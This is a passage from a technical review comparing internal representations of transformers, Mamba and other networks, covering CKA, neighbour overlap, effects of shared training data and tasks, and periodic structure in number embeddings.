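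A small number of tokens could produce much of this concentration. Gabriel and colleagues found that in three of the four transformers they studied, including Pythia, the first token of every text had the longest activation vector. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 1,500 texts, so first tokens made up about 0.3% of their sample. If those vectors were 50 times as long as the others and all pointed the same way, they would account for about 88% of the variance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in large ResNets, where a few images produced the dominant component. Recomputing the three quantities without first tokens would show how much of the difference between architectures remains.

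### Compression and factual probes

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether having one dominant direction means a transformer uses less of its activation space than Mamba. They trained small autoencoders to compress each layer's activations to $r$ dimensions and reconstruct them. They then replaced one token's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

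The predictions of Pythia and Mamba degraded by similar amounts at every layer except Mamba's last, which was much more sensitive. Without that layer, the two models' degradation curves across layers had a correlation of 0.86 with a bottleneck of 64 dimensions and 0.91 with 512. A stricter measure of agreement, which also penalises differences in level, was 0.64 with 64 dimensions and 0.83 with 512. The curves therefore have similar shapes, but the amounts of degradation match less closely when the bottleneck is small.

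The next experiment used Wikipedia sentences that express facts, grouped into 41 relations such as occupation, genre and official language. At the last token of the fact's object, for example "topology" in a sentence about the field of a theorem, a linear classifier had to identify the object. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz limited the classifier's rank by writing its weight matrix as a product of two narrow ones:

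$$W=PQ,\qquad P\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad Q\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times m}$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $m$ is the number of possible objects. The classifier can then use at most $r$ directions.

Accuracy at each rank was similar for the two architectures, and it fell by similar amounts when the researchers removed the largest principal components or kept only those. This information is therefore not especially concentrated in the transformers' dominant direction, despite that direction's large variance.

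The classifier uses activations from just after the models have processed the object, so it can succeed by recognising that word. The experiment therefore shows that both architectures represent words in subspaces of similar size, but not that they recall facts in the same way.

### CKA after whitening

Linear CKA is hard to interpret when only one of the two models has a dominant direction. Suppose two models represent the same 11 features along separate directions. In the first, one feature has 90% of the variance and the other ten have 1% each. In the second, all 11 have equal variance. Both models contain the same information, but their CKA is only 0.33.

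Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whitened the activations first. For a layer with covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$, whitening computes

$$\tilde X=X\,\Sigma_X^{-1/2}$$

so that every direction has variance 1. In the example, this would raise the CKA to 1. They calculated each covariance matrix from 10,000 tokens of general text and used the same matrix for every factual relation. Whitening each relation separately would have removed the differences in variance that make up its particular shape.

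After whitening, similarity was fairly low on general text but much higher when all the inputs came from one relation. The gap was also present without whitening, when similarity between the best-matching layers averaged 0.52 on general text and 0.78 when the inputs shared a relation.

On general text, CKA after full whitening equals the mean squared canonical correlation, so minor directions count as much as major ones. A low score may therefore mean that the models differ in many small directions that contribute little to their predictions. Unrelated representations would also score about 0.2 by chance with 10,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. This chance score rises with fewer inputs, and a single relation probably supplies far fewer than 10,000. That could explain part of the gap. Repeating the comparison with one model's inputs shuffled would show how much.

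Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the higher similarity within relations as local, but CKA is still a global measure here. Restricting the topic narrows the inputs and does not show whether an input has the same nearest neighbours across models.

### Nearest neighbours at equal depth

Neighbour overlap does test local similarity, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that it was high between Pythia and Mamba at corresponding depths, even on general text. The neighbours changed from the early to the late layers, but they changed in similar ways in both models. Falcon and FalconMamba showed the same pattern. Pythia reached this similarity early in training.

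Some of the agreement comes from repeated words in the input. With a shared tokenizer, two occurrences of the same word start with the same embedding within each model, so they are likely to be close neighbours in both models, especially in early layers. Gabriel and colleagues also found high agreement at the embedding layer and attributed it to shared words rather than similar processing.

Researchers compared Mamba-1.4B with Pythia and three transformers from other organisations, using two sets of 160 short texts that they wrote. They counted how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models' representations, which would happen 0.6% of the time by chance.

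| | First set (%) | Second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers, final layer | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Mamba and a transformer, final layer | 23.0 | 30.6 |
| Gap at the final layer (percentage points) | 16 | 17 |
| Gap at 75% of the depth (percentage points) | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The difference between architectures was therefore almost absent three-quarters of the way through the models and largest at the end. Training data is unlikely to be the main reason, because every pair that included Mamba agreed less at the final layer than every pair of transformers, even though Mamba was trained on the same data as Pythia and the transformers were trained on different data from one another.

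In three of the four transformers, neighbours changed substantially at the last layer, and in similar ways. In Mamba, they changed much less and in a different way. Gabriel and colleagues do not claim to know why. They note that averaging over tokens may have understated Mamba's similarity, because its last-token activations separated the types of text better.

The final-layer gap also depends on the measure. The researchers fitted linear maps from one model to another and used them to find the matching text among 32 candidates. The most accurate map, at 97%, was between Mamba and another model. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the models scale and mix their directions, which a linear map can undo.

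### What a layer adds

Two architectures could have similar representations at each depth but differ in how their layers change them. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, studied these changes in five transformers and two Mamba models. For each token, Yoo found the 64 most similar activation vectors at one layer and fitted a linear map from them to the next layer. The map uses only the token's own vector, so the change splits into a part that it can predict, $T(h)$, and a remainder:

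$$h_{l+1}=T(h_l)+r(h_l)$$

In both architectures, the full change pointed almost exactly in the direction the map predicted. The remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted change. Yoo then replaced a layer's output with $T(h_l)$ and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Predictions generally changed more for tokens whose layer output was harder to approximate. The rank correlation between approximation error and change in predictions was 0.80 to 0.91 across the four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 for the two Mamba models, and 0.32 for DistilGPT2, a small transformer.

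The remainder is not simply the contribution of attention or of Mamba's state, because a token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens, and a map fitted to similar vectors can absorb some effects of context. Yoo also stresses that the split depends on which maps are allowed. With 64 examples and a rank of 64, the map is flexible enough that some close alignment is expected.

These results show that updates in the two architectures divide in a similar way. Yoo never compared one model's updates with another's, so Pythia and Mamba may still make different changes.

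### How much diversity survives to the output

Hoang and colleagues tracked representations from a network's input to its output. The revised version of their study covers 21 models, of which six are transformers, nine are state-space or other linear recurrent models, and six are hybrids that combine recurrence with attention. They measured the effective rank of each text's token vectors, as a share of the maximum possible, on seven datasets that included news, dialogue and scientific articles.

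The state-space group reached a slightly higher peak diversity on average, 0.493 against 0.476 for transformers. The groups differed more at the output, where transformers still had 87.3% of their peak diversity, while state-space models had 55.2% and hybrids 56.1%. The recurrent model DeltaNet, which kept 93.1%, and the transformer Qwen2.5-32B, which kept 63.2%, were clear exceptions.

To test whether the architecture itself forces this loss, Hoang and colleagues replaced the models' main weights with random values. This reversed the order, with output diversity in the state-space and hybrid groups averaging three to nine times that of the transformers. Recurrence alone therefore does not compress the representations, and Mamba's late compression depends on what it learns in training.

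They also measured how steadily representations change with depth. They divided the average distance between a layer and the midpoint of its two neighbours by the spread of all the layers. This ratio is 0 if every layer makes the same change. Deeper models tend to have lower ratios, so comparisons at equal depth are the most informative. Among models with 24 layers, state-space models changed more steadily, with ratios of 0.244 to 0.263, compared with 0.289 to 0.324 for transformers.

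The last experiment tested whether a simple classifier could use the activations of a prompt's last token to tell where in the prompt the answer was. The prompt contained 35 key-value pairs in one task and 13 documents in the other. Guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time on the pairs and 14.3% on the documents. The table shows four models of similar size, all trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Mamba2Attn is a version of Mamba2 with some attention layers.

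| Model | Peak diversity | Kept at output (%) | Location among pairs, best / last layer (%) | Location among documents, best / last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.525 | 91.4 | 99.8 / 85.9 | 63.9 / 45.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.606 | 30.1 | 70.7 / 47.1 | 46.5 / 32.8 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 0.488 | 36.0 | 79.8 / 55.1 | 44.6 / 30.0 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | 0.536 | 28.9 | 99.9 / 90.8 | 58.8 / 39.4 |

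Adding attention to Mamba2 made the answer's location much easier to recover, but the model still lost most of its token diversity before the output, so the two properties are largely separate. Across all the models, accuracy peaked before the last layer in both tasks. State-space models did worst when the answer was in the middle of the prompt, where their average accuracy on the documents was 15.2%, barely above chance, compared with 51.7% for transformers.

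Comparing Mamba2 with Mamba2Attn gives better evidence about architecture than the group averages do, because the 21 models differ in training history. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge these differences and suggest training matched models from scratch. They also studied each model separately, and two models with equal effective ranks can still represent the same text differently.

Mamba's fixed-size state may contribute to its weaker location signal by losing information as the model reads, but Yarden and colleagues show that this is not the only problem. They gave Mamba2 models the name to look up before a long phonebook, so a model could in principle ignore every other entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. On long phonebooks, marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy.

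Without the mark, a simple classifier could not reliably tell from a token's representation that its entry was the relevant one until almost ten layers in. The selection gates reflected this only several layers later, after some of the layers that store the number had already made their updates. Raising the gates for only the correct number's tokens made accuracy nearly perfect, so the state had enough room for the number, but the gates had not selected it in time.

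### Older recurrent networks

Apart from work on number embeddings, there is less evidence about LSTMs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer, Mamba and an LSTM on a task that requires updating probabilities over hidden possibilities. The transformer and Mamba arranged their representations similarly, in clusters at the corners of the space of possible beliefs. Information about the model's uncertainty increased gradually across Mamba's layers but sharply in the transformer's later layers. The LSTM failed to carry its beliefs forward.

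Mamba and the LSTM both have a fixed-size state, so the size limit alone cannot explain why only Mamba resembled the transformer. The paper attributes the shared geometry to routing by content, through selection in Mamba and attention in the transformer. But an LSTM's gates also depend on its input, so the important difference may be in how Mamba writes to and reads from its state, or in how well each network trains.

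## Training data and task overlap

Pythia and Mamba learned from the same collection of text, so some of their similarity may come from their data. "The effect of data" can mean four different things, and an experiment on one of them may reveal little about the others. Suppose two networks learn to recognise animals. A researcher could vary:

- shared examples, by giving both networks the same photographs or only some photographs in common;
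- the sample, by giving each network its own photographs, drawn at random from one collection;
- the distribution, by giving one network photographs and the other drawings;
- the amount, by giving both networks a million images instead of a thousand.

Changing the training data often changes the task too. If one network learns to classify birds and another learns to classify cars, they differ in both their training images and the categories they have to distinguish.

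### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100. They computed linear CKA between corresponding layers, first on one dataset's test images and then on the other's. Early layers were similar between networks trained on different datasets, but later layers were not. Trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so the similarity in early layers came from training.

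The two collections contain different photographs and different classes. The later layers may differ because the networks were trained on different photographs, or because one network had to distinguish ten classes and the other a hundred. Separating these causes requires controlling what each pair of networks has in common.

### Pairs with some examples in common

Vu, Li and colleagues released *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* in 2025 and presented a revised version at a conference in 2026. In the 2025 version, they trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, task and amount of data, and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common from none to all. For example, if each network learns from 200 images of a class, an overlap of 0.5 means that they have 100 of those images in common.

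The image classifiers were 18-layer ResNets. The researchers also trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and reconstruct it, and small GPT-style language models. For text, they divided a corpus into 80 equal blocks and assigned blocks to one model or both. They trained ten pairs of models for each image dataset and six for each text dataset, and measured CKA on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

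The table gives the values at each end of the straight lines fitted to the scores. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which pairs shared classes instead of individual examples. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Network and training data | Test images | CKA, no examples shared → all shared | CKA, no classes shared → all shared |
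|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 0.76 → 0.65 |
| | MNIST | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.70 |
| | SVHN | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.39 → 0.63 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| | MNIST | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| | SVHN | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| | MNIST | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
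| | SVHN | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.99 |

Sharing training examples made the classifiers more alike, but on familiar images CKA rose by only 0.12 along the fitted line. Overlap explained 98% of the variation in CKA for both datasets, which measures how closely the scores follow the line rather than how large the effect is.

Two networks trained on exactly the same examples give an approximate seed baseline. On CIFAR-100 this baseline was 0.57, and networks with no training images in common reached 0.45, about four-fifths of it. For language models trained on Shakespeare, similarity rose between no shared examples and identical examples from 0.80 to 0.87 when measured on Shakespeare, from 0.79 to 0.84 on simple children's stories and from 0.78 to 0.85 on Wikipedia text. In these pairs, training on separate samples from the same distribution therefore gave most of the similarity that training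 on the same examples did.

The effect may be smaller still with more data, since two large random samples from one collection resemble each other more closely than two small ones. The experiment did not test this because it held the amount of data fixed.

The relation was much weaker on unfamiliar images, where overlap explained between 6% and 39% of the variation for the classifiers. Vu and colleagues suggest that familiar test images lead to more consistent representations because they resemble the training data. This fits the stronger relation on familiar images but not the similarity scores, which were higher on MNIST and SVHN than on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Digits vary in fewer ways than photographs of a hundred kinds of object, so two networks may represent them more similarly.

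The VAEs scored close to 1 whatever they shared, so no trend could show. The researchers attribute this to the model's small size. Another possible reason is that a VAE has to preserve most of what is in the pixels, so two images that look alike will stay close together in any VAE that works.

### Why shared classes do not isolate the task

In the second experiment, a pair of classifiers shared some of their classes. Each class has its own photographs, so networks that share classes also share images. A rise in CKA could therefore come from the overlap in either tasks or images.

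The number of classes each network learns also changes with the overlap. Two networks that divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 between them learn 50 each, whereas two that share all the classes learn 100 each. The networks with more overlap therefore also had more data and a harder task. The VAEs' loss does not use class labels, so for them sharing more classes only means sharing more images.

Sharing classes raised the classifiers' CKA on unfamiliar images, by up to 0.29, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100's own test images and hardly changed it on TinyImageNet. The researchers noticed that features were more spread out in the networks with high overlap, and argued that this produced larger absolute differences and so a lower CKA. But uniform scaling does not affect CKA, so a wider spread alone cannot lower it. Networks that learn 100 classes may simply have less similar representations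 than networks that learn 50. Comparing networks trained from different seeds at each number of classes would test this.

The language models in this experiment each learned from up to three corpora. As pairs of models shared more corpora, their CKA rose from 0.79 to about 1 on corpora both had seen, and from 0.58 to about 1 on corpora neither had seen. On corpora only one model had seen, the fitted line ended at 1.03, above CKA's maximum of 1, so a straight line is a poor description there.

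Scores near 1 are also surprisingly high for separately trained models, given that pairs sharing all of their Shakespeare text reached only 0.87. The scores may be near 1 because some pairs with full overlap shared a random seed as well as text, which would make them nearly the same model and exaggerate the trend. Every model predicted the next token, so this experiment varied the distribution of the text but not the objective.

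### The same images with different labels

To vary the task alone, Vu and colleagues built a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K. Each image combines a colour, a shape and a digit, so it can have several correct labels. Both networks in a pair train on the same images, and only the labels differ.

Take an image of a red triangle with a 7. With no task overlap, one network might learn to answer "red" and the other "7". With half of the task in common, both might name the colour while one also names the shape and the other also names the digit. With full overlap, both give the same answers. The researchers tested these three levels with 18-layer ResNets, and the fitted lines give the following scores:

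| Test images | No task overlap | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorShapeDigit800K | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SVHN | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Two networks that had seen exactly the same images, but learned unrelated labels, had almost nothing in common on those images. A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose there are four images: red 1, red 2, blue 1 and blue 2. One network keeps only the colour and gives them the activations 1, 1, −1 and −1. The other keeps only the digit and gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives

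$$1-1-1+1=0$$

so their linear CKA is 0. If each network instead had two equally strong and independent features, one of which they shared, the CKA would be 0.5.

This is the clearest result in the study, and it bears on Kapoor and colleagues' explanation for early agreement between seeds, which relied mainly on shared inputs, architecture and early learning. Here, networks with the same inputs and architecture still differed almost completely at the end of training when their tasks differed. The design is extreme, however, because colour and digit can vary independently in artificial images, so a network can discard one of them without doing worse at its task. In photographs, most labels are related, so a network that learns to recognise boats will also learn something about water. The comparison also used only one representation from each network, and the CIFAR results suggest that earlier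 layers would agree more.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that networks are most alike when they are trained to report the same feature of an image, such as its shape or texture. Their similarity, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), depended mainly on the reported feature, even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it. But networks trained on the same task were considerably more alike for some tasks than for others.

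One reason is that some tasks have several quite different solutions. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of two features is present. It could use one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", or it could use one unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second". The first solution gives identical activations to the two inputs with a single feature and places the inputs with neither or both features furthest apart. The second gives identical activations to the inputs with neither or both features and places the two single-feature inputs furthest apart. Both solutions are always correct, but the rank correlation between their distances is −1. Hermann and Lampinen use this kind of task to show that the correlation can be negative, and they leave open why real networks trained on it still tend to agree.

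In recurrent networks, shared tasks have a coarser effect on similarity. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compares how activity changes over time in networks whose training schedules overlap to different degrees. The measure distinguished full, partial and no overlap, but among partly overlapping pairs, similarity did not rise gradually with the number of shared tasks. Networks with no tasks in common started out similar and became less so as they learned.

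### Comparing the effects of data and task

Vu and colleagues ranked their three designs by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. Mutual information was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels on identical images, and 0.747 when both data and task overlapped. They concluded that combined overlap has the strongest effect.

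Mutual information is weak evidence for that ranking because it ignores the direction of a relation, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 counts towards the joint effect just as a rise would. It also doesn't measure the size of a change, and the three figures come from different mixtures of models and datasets. The CKA scores are more informative. Sharing every example instead of none raised CKA by 0.12 or less, while sharing the whole task instead of none raised it by as much as 0.64.

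The 2025 version of *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* described overlap in training data and tasks as driving similarity. The 2026 version claims only that the two are "positively associated", with clear evidence for classification and weaker trends for language generation. It also covers larger language models and image generators, and reports that similar vision models are more often fooled by the same adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause a mistake).

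The more cautious wording is justified for shared classes, where several things changed at once, but is less necessary for the relabelled images, where the researchers changed only the labels. The 2025 experiments are limited mainly because the networks were small and both networks in each pair had the same architecture. Training many such pairs at the scale of modern models would be expensive, so evidence at that scale comes largely from released models, such as seven CLIP models trained on different web datasets.

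### English stories, source code and machine code

With language models, researchers can change the training distribution completely while keeping the objective the same. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, five on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python files, functions in the programming language C, the same functions in assembly code, and the same functions in machine code. Assembly code is a readable form of a processor's basic instructions, and machine code represents those instructions as numbers. All the models used the same tokenizer and training recipe.

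Parra then gave every model the same English sentences from a brain-imaging experiment and computed linear CKA, averaged over the last eight of the twelve blocks. The first five rows below are seed baselines.

| Pair of models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Both trained on English stories | 0.90 |
| Both trained on machine code | 0.86 |
| Both trained on C | 0.81 |
| Both trained on Python | 0.71 |
| Both trained on assembly | 0.69 |
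| Both untrained | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| English stories and code (average) | about 0.51 |
| C and Python | 0.50 |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

Changing the corpus lowered similarity well below the seed baseline in most cases. A C model and an assembly model came closest to the baseline, scoring only 0.07 below two assembly models trained from different seeds. The C and assembly corpora contain the same programs. Models trained on C and Python were less similar, even though those two languages look more alike, so shared content may matter more here than shared notation.

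The score for untrained models comes from a single pair, but it is a useful warning. Two models with random weights were more alike than a C model and a Python model, so training on different corpora can pull networks apart. Chance explains only part of the 0.67. If $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the effective numbers of directions in two representations of $n$ inputs, randomly shuffling the inputs of one gives an expected CKA of

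$$\frac{\sqrt{d_X d_Y}}{n-1}$$

when $d$ is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the variances along the principal components divided by the sum of their squares. For the untrained models it was between 62 and 83, which gives roughly 0.3 for 243 sentences. The rest comes from the architecture, the tokenizer and the sentences themselves. The machine-code models, by contrast, used only about three effective directions, so their 0.86 reflects agreement on very little.

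The comparison is not perfectly controlled. In the same number of updates, training covered the Python corpus 6.8 times but only 35% of the assembly corpus, and 64% of the Python files were exact duplicates. The test sentences also resembled only the English models' training data. Parra therefore does not attribute the differences to the programming languages as such. The models might rank differently if they were tested on code.

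### Models that each know one language

Human languages differ in words and grammar but describe much the same world. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether models can learn similar representations without any common text. They compared transformers from the Goldfish family, each trained on one language with its own vocabulary. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' corpora.

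Researchers fed each model the same sentences in its own language and computed linear CKA for all 36 pairs of nine languages. The average last-layer score was 0.78 when they weighted later tokens more heavily and 0.72 with a plain average over tokens. Shuffling the sentences in one language, so that none was paired with its translation, reduced these scores to 0.17 and 0.15. When the researchers compared aligned words instead of sentences, the score was 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling.

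Zhou and colleagues argue that architecture and surface statistics cannot explain the gap, because the shuffled test uses the same models and sentences. However, a sentence and its translation are usually similar in length and often share names, numbers and punctuation, so shuffling breaks these matches as well as the match in meaning. Pairing each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length would control for length.

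Their stronger evidence comes from moving activations between models. They fitted a rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's on translated sentences, then inserted a rotated English activation into the German model while it was completing a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model switched to the capital that the English activation represented. The two models' representations are therefore similar enough for one model to use the other's, which no CKA score could establish. Conneau and colleagues had aligned separately trained BERT models of different languages in 2020, but did not run this test.

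CKA was higher between models trained on related languages (0.82 for English and German) than between those trained on unrelated ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic). The distance between two languages' grammars was the best predictor of CKA across the 36 pairs (rank correlation −0.64). Pairs with lower average loss on the test sentences also had higher CKA, but the correlation was weaker (−0.43). So even when models share no training examples, their similarity depends on how close their training distributions are.

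The Goldfish models can also be used to test the effect of data quantity, because each language has versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text. Average CKA between languages rose with each increase. The 5 and 10 megabyte versions have 39 million parameters and the other two have 125 million, so the step from 10 to 100 megabytes changes model size as well as data. The architecture is fixed in the other two steps, so the rise there comes from more text. More data also made vision transformers more similar to the version trained on all of JFT-300M, especially in their higher layers, but those models were all trained on images from the same collection. The Goldfish models became more similar across languages even though the added text for each model was in its own language.

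## Number embeddings as a controlled test of data, architecture and optimiser

Similarity scores between whole layers measure how similar models' representations are, but don't identify what the representations have in common. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a single concept with an exact structure, the whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers trained language models of up to 320 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and varied the data, the architecture and the optimiser separately.

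Their tokenizer gives each of these numbers its own token. To process a token, a model first looks up its embedding, here a learned vector of 1,024 entries that is the same wherever the token appears. The number embeddings form a matrix with 1,000 rows. Most of the study concerns this matrix rather than the later layers.

### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$, and $N$ for how many numbers there are. The Fourier transform splits the sequence of embeddings into waves. The power of the wave with period $T$ is

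$$p(T)=\frac1N\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

and it is high if part of the embedding repeats every $T$ numbers. A direction that separates even numbers from odd ones, for example, adds power at period 2.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba and other recurrent models, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. The peaks appeared even when the researchers used no model and replaced each embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text.

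The counts probably have peaks because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours. If multiples of ten are more common, the counts jump at every tenth number, which produces a pattern that is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. This pattern may carry over into the controlled models' embeddings, because these models use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. A common number needs a higher average score as the next token, so the embeddings should vary with the counts along some direction.

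Comparing the strongest frequencies in number embeddings can make models look almost identical. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. However, they chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement. Their RSA scores are better evidence because RSA compares the distances between number embeddings. Every pair of models scored higher on numbers than on 1,000 random tokens.

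### Reading the remainder

Fu and colleagues added a stricter test, in which a linear classifier has to read the remainder of $n$ divided by $T$ from the embedding. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit. They tested each classifier on numbers it had not seen in training, so memorising individual numbers would not help. The score is Cohen's kappa, which sets chance to 0 and perfect accuracy to 100%:

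$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

At period 10, the Transformer scored 85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model with a form of attention that needs only a fixed-size state, scored 78. An LSTM trained on the same data and the raw counts both stayed at chance. The LSTM did so even though it had more power at period 10 than the Transformer.

Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks "spectral convergence" and the readable remainders "geometric convergence". Neither test compares two models directly, and two models could both pass the second even if they arrange the numbers quite differently.

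A score can be low even when the embeddings contain the information. The Transformer scored 85 for the last digit but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5. The last digit determines that remainder, so converting the first classifier's answers would give a score of at least 84. A single linear classifier can fail to recover the remainder if, for instance, numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 form separate groups.

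### Why a peak is not enough

To explain the LSTM's result, Fu and colleagues group the numbers by remainder and write $\mu_r$ for the mean embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ for the overall mean. If $T$ divides $N$, the spread of the group means depends only on the power at period $T$ and its harmonics:

$$\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{\Phi_T}{N},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}p(T/\ell)$$

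Their theorem has two parts:

- If $\Phi_T=0$, no linear classifier can read the remainder better than chance.
- However large $\Phi_T$ is, some embeddings with that much power keep every linear classifier as close to chance as one likes.

For logistic regression, the linear classifier in the study, power at period $T$ is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because the best fit ignores the embeddings when all the group means are equal. Other linear classifiers can beat chance without it. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 have the embeddings 0, −1, 0 and 1. The even and odd groups both average 0, so $\Phi_2=0$, but calling a number odd whenever its embedding is above 0.5 gets three of the four right.

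Fu and colleagues prove the second part with one-dimensional embeddings. They write each number as $n=r+mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below it, and set

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

Take $T=3$, the numbers 0 to 11, and $A=10$:

| Remainder | Numbers | Embeddings with $B=1$ | Embeddings with $B=21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 21, 42, 63 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10, 31, 52, 73 |
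| 2 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 20, 41, 62, 83 |

In both cases, the group means are 10 apart, so $\Phi_3$ is 800. With $B=1$, two cuts along the line separate the groups perfectly. With $B=21$, the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 along the line. A linear classifier for three classes can divide a line into at most three intervals, so it gets at most 6 of the 12 numbers right. With 3,000 numbers, its best accuracy would be 33.4%, barely above chance.

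Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a classifier can ignore the noisy ones. Classifying numbers by remainder is harder when the periodic signal lies in directions where numbers with the same remainder also differ a lot. The power spectrum adds up all the dimensions, so it cannot show whether this is the case. In the LSTM, the highest ratio of variance between remainder groups to variance within them was about 100 times smaller than in the Transformer.

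The LSTM and the Transformer share the same peaks, but a later layer could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings with a linear map. *Convergent Evolution* calls the peaks "a weak diagnostic" on its project page for this reason. Token frequencies might also raise CKA or neighbour overlap between language models. A useful control would be a model trained on text that preserves only those frequencies.

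### Changing the data

Fu and colleagues trained such a model, along with others that lost less information. All were Transformers trained with the same optimiser, and the normal context was 1,024 tokens.

| Change to the training | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
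| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Each number isolated from all others | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled independently | chance |

The peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. Resampling replaces every number with a random draw from the overall distribution, so a model can learn how common each number is but not where it occurs. Frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but readable remainders require information about which tokens occur together.

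That information comes from more than one source. Swapping keeps natural sequences of numbers but removes their connection to the surrounding words, while isolation keeps the words but stops numbers from interacting. Both models scored above chance but well below the original.

The experiment cannot measure exactly how much each source contributes, because Fu and colleagues isolated numbers by blocking attention across boundaries placed between them. This also shortens the context, and shorter contexts contain fewer numbers.

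To test whether the difference affects later learning, they trained the original and resampled models further on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The original model learned faster, which suggests that readable remainders are useful. However, the resampled model had never seen numbers in meaningful contexts and may have lacked other knowledge.

### Changing the architecture and optimiser

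The next comparison keeps the text fixed and varies the optimiser, using either AdamW or Muon. AdamW scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it.

| Architecture | Muon, period 10 | AdamW, period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
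| LSTM | not tested | chance |

Muon helped the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW, so the optimiser can change which architecture looks best. Its effect on the embeddings is indirect, because Muon updated only the weight matrices inside the network and AdamW updated the embeddings in every run. The learning rate for those matrices was also ten times higher with Muon, so the table does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

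The LSTM was trained only with AdamW, so the fair comparison is with the AdamW-trained Transformer's 72.1. The LSTM also had fewer parameters outside the embeddings, 101 million against 189 million. Fu and colleagues attribute its failure to architecture rather than capacity, because a version with four layers did no better or worse than the one with twelve. But the four-layer version is smaller, so its failure doesn't rule out the possibility that both lacked capacity.

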